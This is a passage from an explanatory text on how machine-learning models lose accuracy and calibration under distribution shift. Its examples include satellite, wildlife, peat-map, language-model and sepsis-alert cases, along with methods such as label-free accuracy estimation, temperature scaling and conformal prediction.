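On FMoW, the model's accuracy on African images fell from 69.1% in the familiar years to 32.3% in the later years, while its accuracy in every other region stayed above 55%. In the familiar years, it was more accurate in Africa than in Asia, Europe or the Americas, so checking accuracy by region would not have revealed a problem. Africa had few training images, but Oceania had even fewer and had the highest accuracy in the later years. Koh and colleagues suspect that Africa's infrastructure differs more from that of the data-rich regions and may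 have changed faster. Continents may also be too coarse a unit. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the same images by country because buildings and land vary so much within a continent.

In PovertyMap, the overall correlation is high partly because towns are richer than the countryside and the model can tell them apart. Ranking villages against each other is harder, and the rural correlation was consistently lower. The published scores do not identify the country with the worst results. Koh and colleagues give an example of how concept shift could occur between countries. Metal roofs indicate richer households in Kenya and Uganda but may indicate poorer ones in another country.

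A lower score could also mean that the new places are harder. Koh and colleagues tested this by moving some data from the later years, or from the test countries, into the training set while keeping its size the same. Accuracy in FMoW's worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, and the rural correlation in the PovertyMap test countries rose from 0.46 to 0.60, so unfamiliarity caused much of the drop. They didn't run this check on iWildCam, but they had assigned its cameras to the training and test sets at random, so both sets should be about equally hard. Three training methods designed for such shifts generally did no better than ordinary training on these datasets.

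### What newer evidence adds

Those scores are from 2020 image networks, and a current model would probably do better on the same tests. But in recent studies of wildlife and satellite images, models still perform worse in new places, though the size of the drop varies widely.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which adapts open models to British wildlife, cites a study of six networks on images from Parks Canada. The best network was right on 95.6% of images from the training locations and 68.7% of those from new ones. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a much better result from Gabon, where a model was 90% accurate on 23,868 images from 227 new camera stations. A model trained in the United States got 81.8% on Canadian images of the same species. These figures come from different species, cameras and models, so an ecologist can't use any one of them to predict accuracy at a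 new site. *Standing on Open Shoulders* also cites an evaluation of wildlife-recognition platforms on users' own photographs, which concluded that most users would still need to review the predictions.

Many researchers who work with satellite images now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of images. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026) tested one of these, Prithvi-EO-2.0, on floods around the world. The model lost more accuracy on unfamiliar events than the roughly 5% that an earlier study had reported. Land cover and atmospheric conditions at a site mattered more than whether the region was new. If that holds more widely, the locations of the training data are a poor guide to where a model will fail. A model may be more likely to fail in a valley near its training sites that has different vegetation than in a similar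 landscape on another continent.

### When accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

An operator choosing between models usually has labelled data only from familiar places. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined whether the model that does best in those places also does best elsewhere. They trained about 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data.

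On many datasets the points fall close to a straight line, once both axes use a probit scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy away}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy at home}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 100%, so that going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. For FMoW, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. Changing the type of network, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

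The line usually lies below the diagonal, so accuracy away from home is predictable but lower. For example, with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$, a model with 90% accuracy at home has about 82% away, and one with 97.5% at home has about 91.5% away.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. In it, the two classes are round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift moves the clouds' centres closer together by a factor $\alpha$, widens the clouds by a factor $\gamma$, and pushes the centres in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction any given classifier relies on, so the push hardly affects the classifiers. The other two changes affect every linear classifier in the same way, which gives a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

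The theory also suggests that the line should fail in some cases, such as when a shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to small photographs. The line explained 93% of the variation when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs, and 44% when the noise was unstructured.

The pattern failed most badly on Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset in which models look for tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. A buyer could not tell these models apart by their accuracy at the familiar hospitals. Koh and colleagues saw large differences even between ten runs of one network with the same settings. Adding a single slide from the new hospital to the training set raised average accuracy on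 the other slides from 71.0% to 82.9%.

iWildCam is an intermediate case. The line explained 88.1% of the variation among models that had first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but only 53.6% among models that had not. The two groups also followed different lines, so a home score meant something different for each. On an earlier version of the dataset, which divided the familiar photographs differently, the trend was weaker.

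Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on unfamiliar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. Shortcuts can have the same effect because they add to the irrelevant features.

An operator can reasonably use the home score to choose between models if earlier tests on a similar shift have shown a line. The operator can't use it to predict how far accuracy will fall in a particular new place, because drawing the line requires labelled data from that place, and with those labels the operator could measure the accuracy directly.

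### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled images from a new place are usually easy to get. Averaging a model's confidence scores on these images gives a reliable estimate of its accuracy only if the scores are calibrated in the new place. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different method, average thresholded confidence (ATC).

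It starts with labelled images from familiar places that the model did not train on. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and the model gets 800 right. The operator sorts them by confidence and finds the value $t$ that leaves exactly 200 images below it, as many as the model got wrong. In this example $t$ might be 0.70. She then runs the model on, say, 10,000 unlabelled images from the new place and counts how many score below 0.70. If 3,500 do, she estimates an error rate of 35% and an accuracy of 65%. In symbols, with $s(x)$ as the confidence on image $x$, the threshold satisfies

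$$P_{\text{home}}\bigl(s(x) < t\bigr) = P_{\text{home}}(\text{wrong answer})$$

and the estimated error in the new place is $P_{\text{new}}(s(x) < t)$.

At home, the choice of $t$ makes the number of wrong answers above it equal to the number of right answers below it, so the two cancel in the total. Unlike an automation threshold, $t$ therefore doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. The method assumes that the two numbers will still cancel in the new place. If the model gives confident wrong answers to unfamiliar images, too many errors will fall above $t$ and the estimate will be too optimistic.

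The assumption often held well enough. On FMoW, average confidence differed from true accuracy by 33.5 percentage points, or by 12.8 after temperature scaling, while ATC's estimate was off by about 2.7 points. Across image and text datasets, ATC's estimates were usually two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

ATC did worse when the new data contained new kinds of things. In one set of tests, models learned broad categories from some subtypes and were then tested on other subtypes of the same categories. The estimates from the better version of ATC were off by 6.6 to 18.3 points on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 points when the subtypes were familiar. It still beat the other methods. But an ecologist would get a worse estimate when a new camera photographs unfamiliar species than when only the lighting differs, even though she needs a good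 estimate more when the species are unfamiliar.

### Why every such estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy under every kind of shift, because unlabelled images don't show what their correct labels are.

The roofs in PovertyMap give a simple example, here with invented numbers. In the training data, 50 of 100 villages are wealthy, and 45 of those have mostly metal roofs. Of the 50 poor villages, 15 have metal roofs and 35 have thatch. A model that answers "wealthy" for metal and "poor" for thatch is right for 80 of the 100. In a new country, satellite images show metal roofs in only 36 of 100 villages and thatch in the other 64. The model's accuracy there depends on why metal roofs are less common.

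| What changed | Right on metal roofs | Right on thatch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of roofs, but not what a roof says about wealth (covariate shift) | 27 of 36 | 56 of 64 | 83% |
| The share of wealthy villages, but not how each group builds (label shift) | 9 of 36 | 63 of 64 | 72% |
| What each roof says about wealth, which is now the reverse (concept shift) | 9 of 36 | 8 of 64 | 17% |

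The images are the same in all three rows, and so are the model's answers and confidence scores. Any method that uses only these and the home data gives the same estimate for all three, so it will be wrong in at least two. The operator can reweight the home data and get the right figure if she knows that only the mix of inputs has changed, or only how common each answer is, but she has to learn this from something other than the images.

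A small labelled sample avoids the problem. If the true accuracy is about 70%, checking 200 randomly chosen images gives an estimate with a margin of roughly six points either way. That margin assumes the images are independent. Photographs from the same camera are not, so 200 photographs from 40 cameras give a more reliable estimate than 200 from one. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which tests a model for African wildlife on datasets absent from its training, accounts for this dependence by resampling whole camera sites when it calculates the margin.

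### The peat map of England

In May 2025, Natural England, the government's nature agency, published a national map of peat that it had made largely with machine learning. Peat stores carbon and regulates water, and much of England's lowland peat is productive farmland. *A new peat map for England* (2025) reports that the models learned from more than 300,000 data points from field surveys, and that their overall accuracy was over 95% for the extent of peaty soil and 94% for vegetation and land cover. The agency said that decisions about a particular site also need local evidence.

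Farmers and their representatives soon found mistakes. Farmers Weekly's *Flawed peat map risks land use and funding mistakes* reported that the map showed peat on limestone and archaeological features, and that in some upland areas the system had classified evening shadows as bare peat. In *Accurate baseline data ‘essential’ for new peatland map*, the National Farmers' Union said it had raised the problems with Defra, the environment department, and asked members to report how well the map matched their own soils.

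On 10 July 2025 the environment minister Mary Creagh defended the government's checks on the map. In a written answer about the accuracy of its AI-derived data, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Peatlands* (2025), she said the map had gone through "a rigorous science assurance process" involving Natural England, Defra and external peer reviewers.

Both sides could be right, because a map with high overall accuracy can still be wrong about many of the squares it marks as peat where peat is uncommon. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 squares are peaty, and the map misses 10 of them and wrongly marks 40 others. The map is 95% accurate, but 40 of the 130 squares it marks as peat, or 31%, are wrong. Those 40 could all lie in one type of landscape. The complaints can't be used to estimate the real error rate, since farmers are much more likely to report a wrong field than a correct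 one.

The complaints also don't establish that distribution shift caused the errors. A model can misclassify a shadow as bare peat even in places just like its training sites, and some of the survey data may have been wrong. To find the cause, researchers would need to compare the sites with errors to the training sites. To measure how common the errors are, they would need new soil samples from randomly chosen places, with separate results for each type of landscape.

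The consequences depend on how people use the map. FarmingUK's *New national peat map to shape environmental and agricultural policies* notes that the map doesn't change anyone's land-use rights but will probably inform future policy and regulation. Farmers Weekly reported that forestry tools and the national Land Use Framework already use it, and that farmers could waste time or face penalties if it classifies their land wrongly. Natural England publishes the map's accuracy and confidence as separate layers, so a forestry tool that imports only the peat layer would display doubtful and certain fields the same way.

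## Laboratory tests of confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Shortcuts explain some of the confident mistakes on X-rays and wildlife photographs, but a classifier can also be confidently wrong without using a shortcut, partly because of how it calculates its confidence score. Researchers have studied this problem in the laboratory, where they can control how unfamiliar the inputs are.

### How a classifier calculates its confidence

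The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces a number for each possible answer, called a logit. A higher logit favours that answer. Logits can be negative or larger than 1, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for answer $k$. The classifier picks the answer with the highest probability and reports that probability as its confidence.

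With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, so adding 100 to both would not change it. The confidence equals $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$, so a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%.

Softmax only compares the listed answers with each other, and their probabilities always add up to 1, so the calculation doesn't measure how familiar the input is. Suppose a network trained only to tell cats from dogs receives a photograph of a toaster, and its logits are 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". It reports a cat with 88% confidence, just as it would for a real cat with the same logits. It would report low confidence only if the toaster's logits were nearly equal, and ordinary training does nothing to make them so, because the training data contain no toasters.

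### Why confidence can rise with distance from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence approaches 100% on extreme inputs in ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. The units in these networks pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero.

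A graph of each unit's response consists of two straight pieces. A network of such units therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't re-enter a region it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, the gap between the leading answer and any other answer is

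$$\text{gap}(\alpha x) = c\,\alpha + d$$

where $c$ and $d$ are fixed numbers. For almost every starting input $c$ is positive, provided that no two answers have logits with exactly the same slopes in that region. The gap then grows without limit, and the confidence tends to 1.

For example, with two classes and $d = 0$, an input with a gap of 2 gets a confidence of 88%. An input three times as far out in the same direction has a gap of 6 and gets a confidence of 99.8%, even though it may be much less like anything in the training data.

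Dividing all the logits by 3 wouldn't prevent this, because an input three times as far out would have the original gap again. Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed, don't have this problem because their logits depend on how close an input is to the training examples. When an input is far from every one of them, all the logits approach zero and the probabilities become nearly equal, so a classifier with ten classes would report a confidence of about 10%.

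The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to photographs, whose pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore tested images of random noise, multiplying the pixel values until a network reported 99.9% confidence. Across four networks, the median multiplier ranged from 1.5 to 28. The multiplied images were no longer valid, but when the researchers cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

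Ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things also got high confidence scores. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence fell only from 95% on test images from that collection to 80% on photographs of house numbers, for which none of its ten answers could be right.

### Overconfidence on familiar data

Networks can be overconfident even when the inputs are familiar. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165. A five-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 0.049, although it was less accurate.

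They traced much of the overconfidence to training. The usual penalty for each training example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still reduce the penalty by widening the gaps between logits. Raising the confidence in a correct answer from 88% to 99.8% cuts the penalty from about 0.13 to 0.002. The wider gaps carry over to new images, where the network isn't right nearly as often. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the average penalty on those images rose, because the confident mistakes incurred larger penalties.

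Temperature scaling reverses some of this by dividing every logit by the number $T$ that gives the lowest penalty on held-out data. With $T = 3$, a gap of 6 shrinks to 2, and a confidence of 99.8% falls to 88%. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 for the 110-layer network, and from 0.055 to 0.019 for a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

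Newer networks show the same pattern. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.092 for a standard 50-layer network on CIFAR-100. It also tracks the calibration of several models during training, including Llama3-8B, an open language model fine-tuned on science questions. Calibration was best early in training. Further training added little accuracy but made the scores much more overconfident, especially on examples the early model had been unsure about.

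### What happens as images get worse

Guo and colleagues chose and tested their temperatures on the same kind of data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) examined what happens when the test data change. They trained networks on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity. Every corrupted image kept its original label, so they could measure accuracy and calibration at each level.

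One study compared ordinary softmax confidence with temperature scaling and several other methods, including an ensemble of ten networks trained on the same data from different random starting settings. An ensemble averages its members' probabilities, so disagreement among them lowers its confidence. For example, if five networks assign a 95% probability that a blurred image shows a cat and the other five assign a 95% probability that it shows a dog, the average is 50% for each.

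They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, using a dataset of 37 million examples. To imitate how the categories in such data change over time, they replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones. The table gives the ECE across all the shifted versions of each dataset.

| Dataset and method | Median ECE | ECE exceeded in a quarter of versions |
|---|---|---|
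| CIFAR-10, ordinary softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, ordinary softmax | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks, ordinary softmax | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Ad clicks, temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Ad clicks, ensemble | 0.100 | 0.141 |

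Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly corrupted images, but its ECE rose sharply at higher intensities because a temperature that suits clean images is too low for badly corrupted ones. It still did better than no adjustment on images, but on the advertising data it did slightly worse than no adjustment.

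Ensembles did best on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the normal one, so the benefit came from combining different networks and not just from greater total size. An operator using an ensemble has to run every network on every case.

Averaging helps only when the networks disagree. Ten networks trained on the same X-rays could all learn to recognise the same hospital and give the same wrong answers. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. The ensemble did best again, but fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

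### Newer image models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, August 2026) reports a similar test on satellite images. It compares 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a smaller classifier to use. Most had already learned from large image collections, some of satellite or aerial images and others of everyday photographs. The researchers kept the encoders fixed, trained classifiers on clear images, and then added simulated cloud and other disturbances.

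On two datasets for which all the encoders received ordinary colour images, average ECE on clear images was nearly the same for the satellite encoders (0.023) and the everyday encoders (0.024). At the third level of cloud, the average rose to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the everyday ones. Training on satellite images therefore made calibration worse under cloud. As the images deteriorated, the numbers from the satellite encoders changed less than those from the everyday encoders but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. A classifier is unlikely to lower its confidence when it receives numbers much like those it learned from.

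At the highest level of cloud, average accuracy was 15%, but a rule that abstained on low confidence still accepted nearly every image. Temperature scaling and ensembles didn't fix the problem. Ensembles may have helped less here than in Ovadia and colleagues' tests because the encoders stayed fixed, so all the members received the same degraded numbers. A Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers that introduced models of this kind, and none reported how well its model's confidence matched its accuracy.

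Other image models stay well calibrated under some shifts. *M-PFT* (2026) tested models that match images with text on four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions. Their average ECE was 0.039 without further training, and the paper's training method reduced it to 0.020. This is possibly because such models learn from very large and varied collections, so a sketch may not be unfamiliar to them, although the same dataset can be a large shift for other models.

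### Language models

A language model that writes its answers also uses softmax, but to choose each next token, which is a word or part of a word. A high probability means the token is a likely continuation, and a fluent wrong answer can consist entirely of likely tokens. To get a confidence score, a developer can average these probabilities over the whole response or ask the model to state the chance that its answer is right.

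*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested both methods on nine open reasoning models, using mathematics problems and general questions. The average ECE was 0.197 for token probabilities and 0.268 for written estimates. The average AUROCs were 0.655 and 0.635, respectively, so neither method separated right answers from wrong ones very well.

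Training can improve the written estimates considerably. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Their method, also called CALIBER, has the model write one confidence estimate before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. Training compares the first estimate with the model's success rate over several attempts at the same problem, and the second with whether that particular answer is right.

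The penalty for each estimate is the square of its error, so the average penalty is lowest when the estimate matches the answer's chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, an estimate of 100% has an average penalty of 0.4 × 1² = 0.40, while an estimate of 60% has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Ordinary training rewards only right answers, so it favors neither estimate.

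Finlay and colleagues then tested the models on new mathematics problems and on three sets of questions from outside mathematics. GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions, TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that these models rarely get right. The table compares the larger model after ordinary training and after CALIBER, using the confidence estimate it writes after answering.

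| Test | Ordinary: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | CALIBER: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 59.9% | 0.400 | 0.503 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 57.4% | 0.418 | 0.509 | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5.1% | 0.942 | 0.506 | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

After ordinary training, the model's confidence estimates were almost useless for identifying wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the model must have been about 99% confident on average while getting 5% of the answers right. CALIBER improved calibration on all four tests with little loss of accuracy. Expected calibration error was almost as low on GPQA as on mathematics, even though the model had learned to estimate its confidence only on mathematics problems.

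The improvement carried over less well to SimpleQA. With an ECE of 0.399 and 4.9% accuracy, the average confidence was probably around 45%, about nine times the accuracy. The smaller model's ECE there was 0.296, lower but still high.

Finlay and colleagues also tried swapping the two training targets. This raised the ECE of both models on the three unfamiliar tests, and the larger model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.025 to 0.143. But on the mathematics problems, the smaller model had a slightly lower ECE with the targets swapped (0.024) than without (0.028). Choosing between the smaller model's two versions by their mathematics ECE would therefore have meant picking the one with worse calibration on the unfamiliar tests.

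A confidence score can also have a low ECE but barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A third version of the larger model, which wrote its estimate only before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics but an AUROC of 0.508. It seems to have given nearly the same confidence to every problem.

These are fairly small models, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest systems. The researchers also used the mathematics test, but not the other three, to choose which stage of training to report, so the mathematics results may look slightly better than they should.

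### Recalibration that makes things worse

Zollo and colleagues' own method also adjusts confidence scores, but it doesn't require correct answers. A model answers each question in a set twice, and the method records whether the two answers agree. The simplest version then adjusts the token probabilities to match how often answers with similar probabilities agree. This works to the extent that agreement is a good guide to correctness.

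The method reduced the average ECE from 0.102 to 0.045 on mathematics questions like those used for the adjustment. When the researchers made the adjustment on one mathematics dataset and tested it on another, the ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the raw token probabilities. Like temperature scaling on the advertising data, the adjustment made calibration worse when the relationship it relied on had changed.

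A more elaborate version first trains a small model to predict agreement from the language model's internal state. It did better, with an ECE of 0.095 across the two mathematics datasets. Averaged over shifts in language, mathematics and general questions, its ECE was 0.110, compared with 0.175 for the raw token probabilities. Asking the language model each question 100 times and measuring agreement directly gave 0.074, but this requires 100 extra answers per case and fails if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

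### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An operator can try to detect unfamiliar inputs and send them to a person, rather than correct the confidence score. An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a familiarity score and flags those below a threshold, regardless of the classifier's confidence. At least one hospital system for detecting sepsis similarly declines to make a prediction when a case is unfamiliar.

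The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence as the familiarity score. In Hein and colleagues' tests, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence separated familiar images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.850, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. If 10 of every 1,000 images were house numbers, the detector would flag about 50 familiar images and only 2 of the 10 house numbers.

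Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give low confidence to noise images, including noise they had altered to raise the confidence as much as possible. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, and the share of them accepted at the same setting fell from 78% to 12%. The error rate on CIFAR-10 didn't rise.

The new training hardly helped with images from CIFAR-100, which are small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but mostly show other things. The network had learned to recognise inputs that look very different, but it still accepted 71% of these images, and its average confidence stayed at 76%. Operators would often face unfamiliar cases that resemble familiar ones in this way. For example, a new species on a wildlife camera appears among the same trees as the familiar animals, and a new type of customer request uses mostly familiar words.

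A developer could instead train a separate generative model to estimate how probable an input is. Hein and colleagues cite work showing that such models can also assign high probabilities to inputs unlike their training data. *Trust Issues* (2020) argues that uncertainty estimates don't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs in tables of patient data either.

Even a perfect detector would miss some failures, because under label shift or concept shift every input can look familiar while the scores become wrong. A detector can also flag harmless cases, such as photographs from a new camera that the classifier still labels correctly, creating unnecessary work for people.

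### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are uncalibrated or poor, because the method checks them against labelled cases.

Suppose a bank wants 90% coverage from its message router and has 99 labelled messages that the router didn't learn from. The bank scores the router's error on each message as 1 minus the probability the router gave to the correct answer. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, which might be 0.85. For a new message, the bank keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.15, since those answers would score 0.85 or lower. If the router gives "complaint" 0.55, "billing" 0.30 and "technical" 0.10, the resulting set is "complaint" and "billing". In general,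 with $n$ labelled cases and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the method uses the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.

The guarantee holds if the 99 old messages and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally likely. The new message's score for its correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct answer.

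However, coverage is an average over all messages. An operator would probably automate the messages with only one answer in their set and send the rest to people. Out of 1,000 messages, 600 might have a single answer, and the 90% guarantee allows about 100 errors overall. If all 100 were among those 600, about 17% of the automated decisions would be wrong, even though the guarantee still held.

Under distribution shift, the new message is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. If new messages tend to be harder, more than 10% of them will score above 0.85, and the sets will miss the correct answer too often. The sets may not get larger, because if the router gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the set contains only that answer. The guaranteed thresholds that Saeed and colleagues tested for ticket routing failed on new subjects because they needed a similar assumption. Zollo and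 colleagues note that their method's theoretical guarantee also no longer applies under shift.

A weighted version of conformal prediction restores the guarantee under covariate shift. It gives each labelled case a weight according to how much more common such inputs are in the new setting:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_d(x)}{P_t(x)}$$

The method then chooses the lowest threshold $q$ for which the labelled cases with scores up to $q$ carry at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight:

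$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x)} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of labelled case $i$, and $x$ is the new input. The new input's weight appears only in the denominator, which makes the threshold slightly more cautious.

For example, an ecologist has 1,000 labelled photographs, 900 taken by day and 100 at night. An unweighted threshold misses the correct animal in 5% of the day photographs and 55% of the night ones, which makes 45 + 55 = 100 misses, or 90% coverage. At a new site, half the photographs are taken at night. The same threshold would miss the correct animal in 30% of them overall (half of 5% plus half of 55%), so coverage would fall to 70%.

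The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a day photograph and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a night photograph, so each group has a total weight of 500. The ecologist raises the threshold until the missed photographs carry about a tenth of the total weight. This might happen when the sets miss 2% of the day photographs and 18% of the night ones, for a missed weight of 10 + 90 = 100 out of 1,000. Coverage at the new site is then about 90%, but the sets are larger, so she has more photographs to check herself.

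This method requires her to know the weights. Here she only needs the share of night photographs, but real inputs differ in many ways at once. A common approach is to train a second classifier to predict whether an unlabelled input came from the old or the new setting, and to calculate the weights from its probabilities. If the estimated weights are inaccurate, the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

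The old data must also include every kind of input that occurs in the new setting. If the labelled photographs included none taken at night, there would be no night photographs to weight, and if they included only a few, the threshold would depend heavily on those few. Even in this example, the unequal weights leave the 1,000 photographs with about as much statistical information as 360 equally weighted ones. Correct weights also don't help if the relationship between inputs and answers has changed, as with the metal roofs that indicate wealth in one country and poverty in another.

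### What confidence scores can still do

Confidence scores that are too high on unfamiliar cases may still rank those cases usefully by how likely the answers are to be correct. On TriviaQA, the larger CALIBER model had an ECE five times as high as on mathematics, but its AUROC was also higher, at 0.857 against 0.797. An operator could check the least confident answers first and expect to find many of the mistakes. Zollo and colleagues found that abstaining on low-scoring answers improved the accuracy of the rest, and that their learned scores did this better than token probabilities or written estimates.

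An operator can then use labels from the new setting to correct the percentages. If people check 500 local answers and find that those scoring above 0.9 are right 70% of the time, the operator can lower the reported confidence for such answers to about 0.7. Zollo and colleagues tested a more thorough version, using 400 questions with known answers to train a confidence score and then recalibrate it. On other questions from the same dataset, the score's average ECE was 0.051, compared with 0.197 for raw token probabilities.

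Recalibration can't improve a poor ranking or make more answers safe to automate. In the example with 500 local answers, those that scored above 0.9 before recalibration would no longer pass that threshold, so people would have to handle them. On SimpleQA, where the larger CALIBER model got about one answer in twenty right, nearly every question would go to a person if the confidence scores were accurate.

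## A sepsis alarm used at hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis accounts for about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that checks patients' records for signs of sepsis. One of the most widely used programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic Systems' electronic health record. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 of the model in August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used version 1.

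### What the model computes

Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means higher risk. Version 1, from 2018, is a logistic regression. It adds up facts from the patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and drugs, using the same weights at every hospital. Version 2, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A hospital can also tune version 2 on data from its own past patients.

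Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes how alerts from version 1 worked in two county emergency departments in Houston. Once a patient's score reached 6, the threshold Epic recommended, a pop-up interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened the patient's chart. The alert prompts staff to consider treating for sepsis. The model isn't a decision agent, because staff make the decision, but it influences which patients get their attention first.

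A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They tested version 2 of the model at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. No more than half of the patients who scored above the threshold had sepsis, however high the threshold was set.

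### Version 1 in other hospitals

In 2021 Andrew Wong and a team at the University of Michigan found that version 1 had an AUROC of only 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Dutta and colleagues summarise later studies by other teams, which found AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.62.

These studies also defined sepsis differently. The Michigan team adapted a federal quality measure, while the study that found an AUROC of 0.83 used diagnosis codes. But when Wong and colleagues later applied one definition at four health systems, version 1's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so differences in definition can't explain all the variation.

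Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 emergency visits in Houston in 2023. The alert appeared in 7,183 of them, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of those, or 7.6%. By that standard, the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases. When they counted sepsis at any time during the hospital stay, 31.4% of visits with an alert involved sepsis, and the alert caught 41.5% of cases. However, about half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun.

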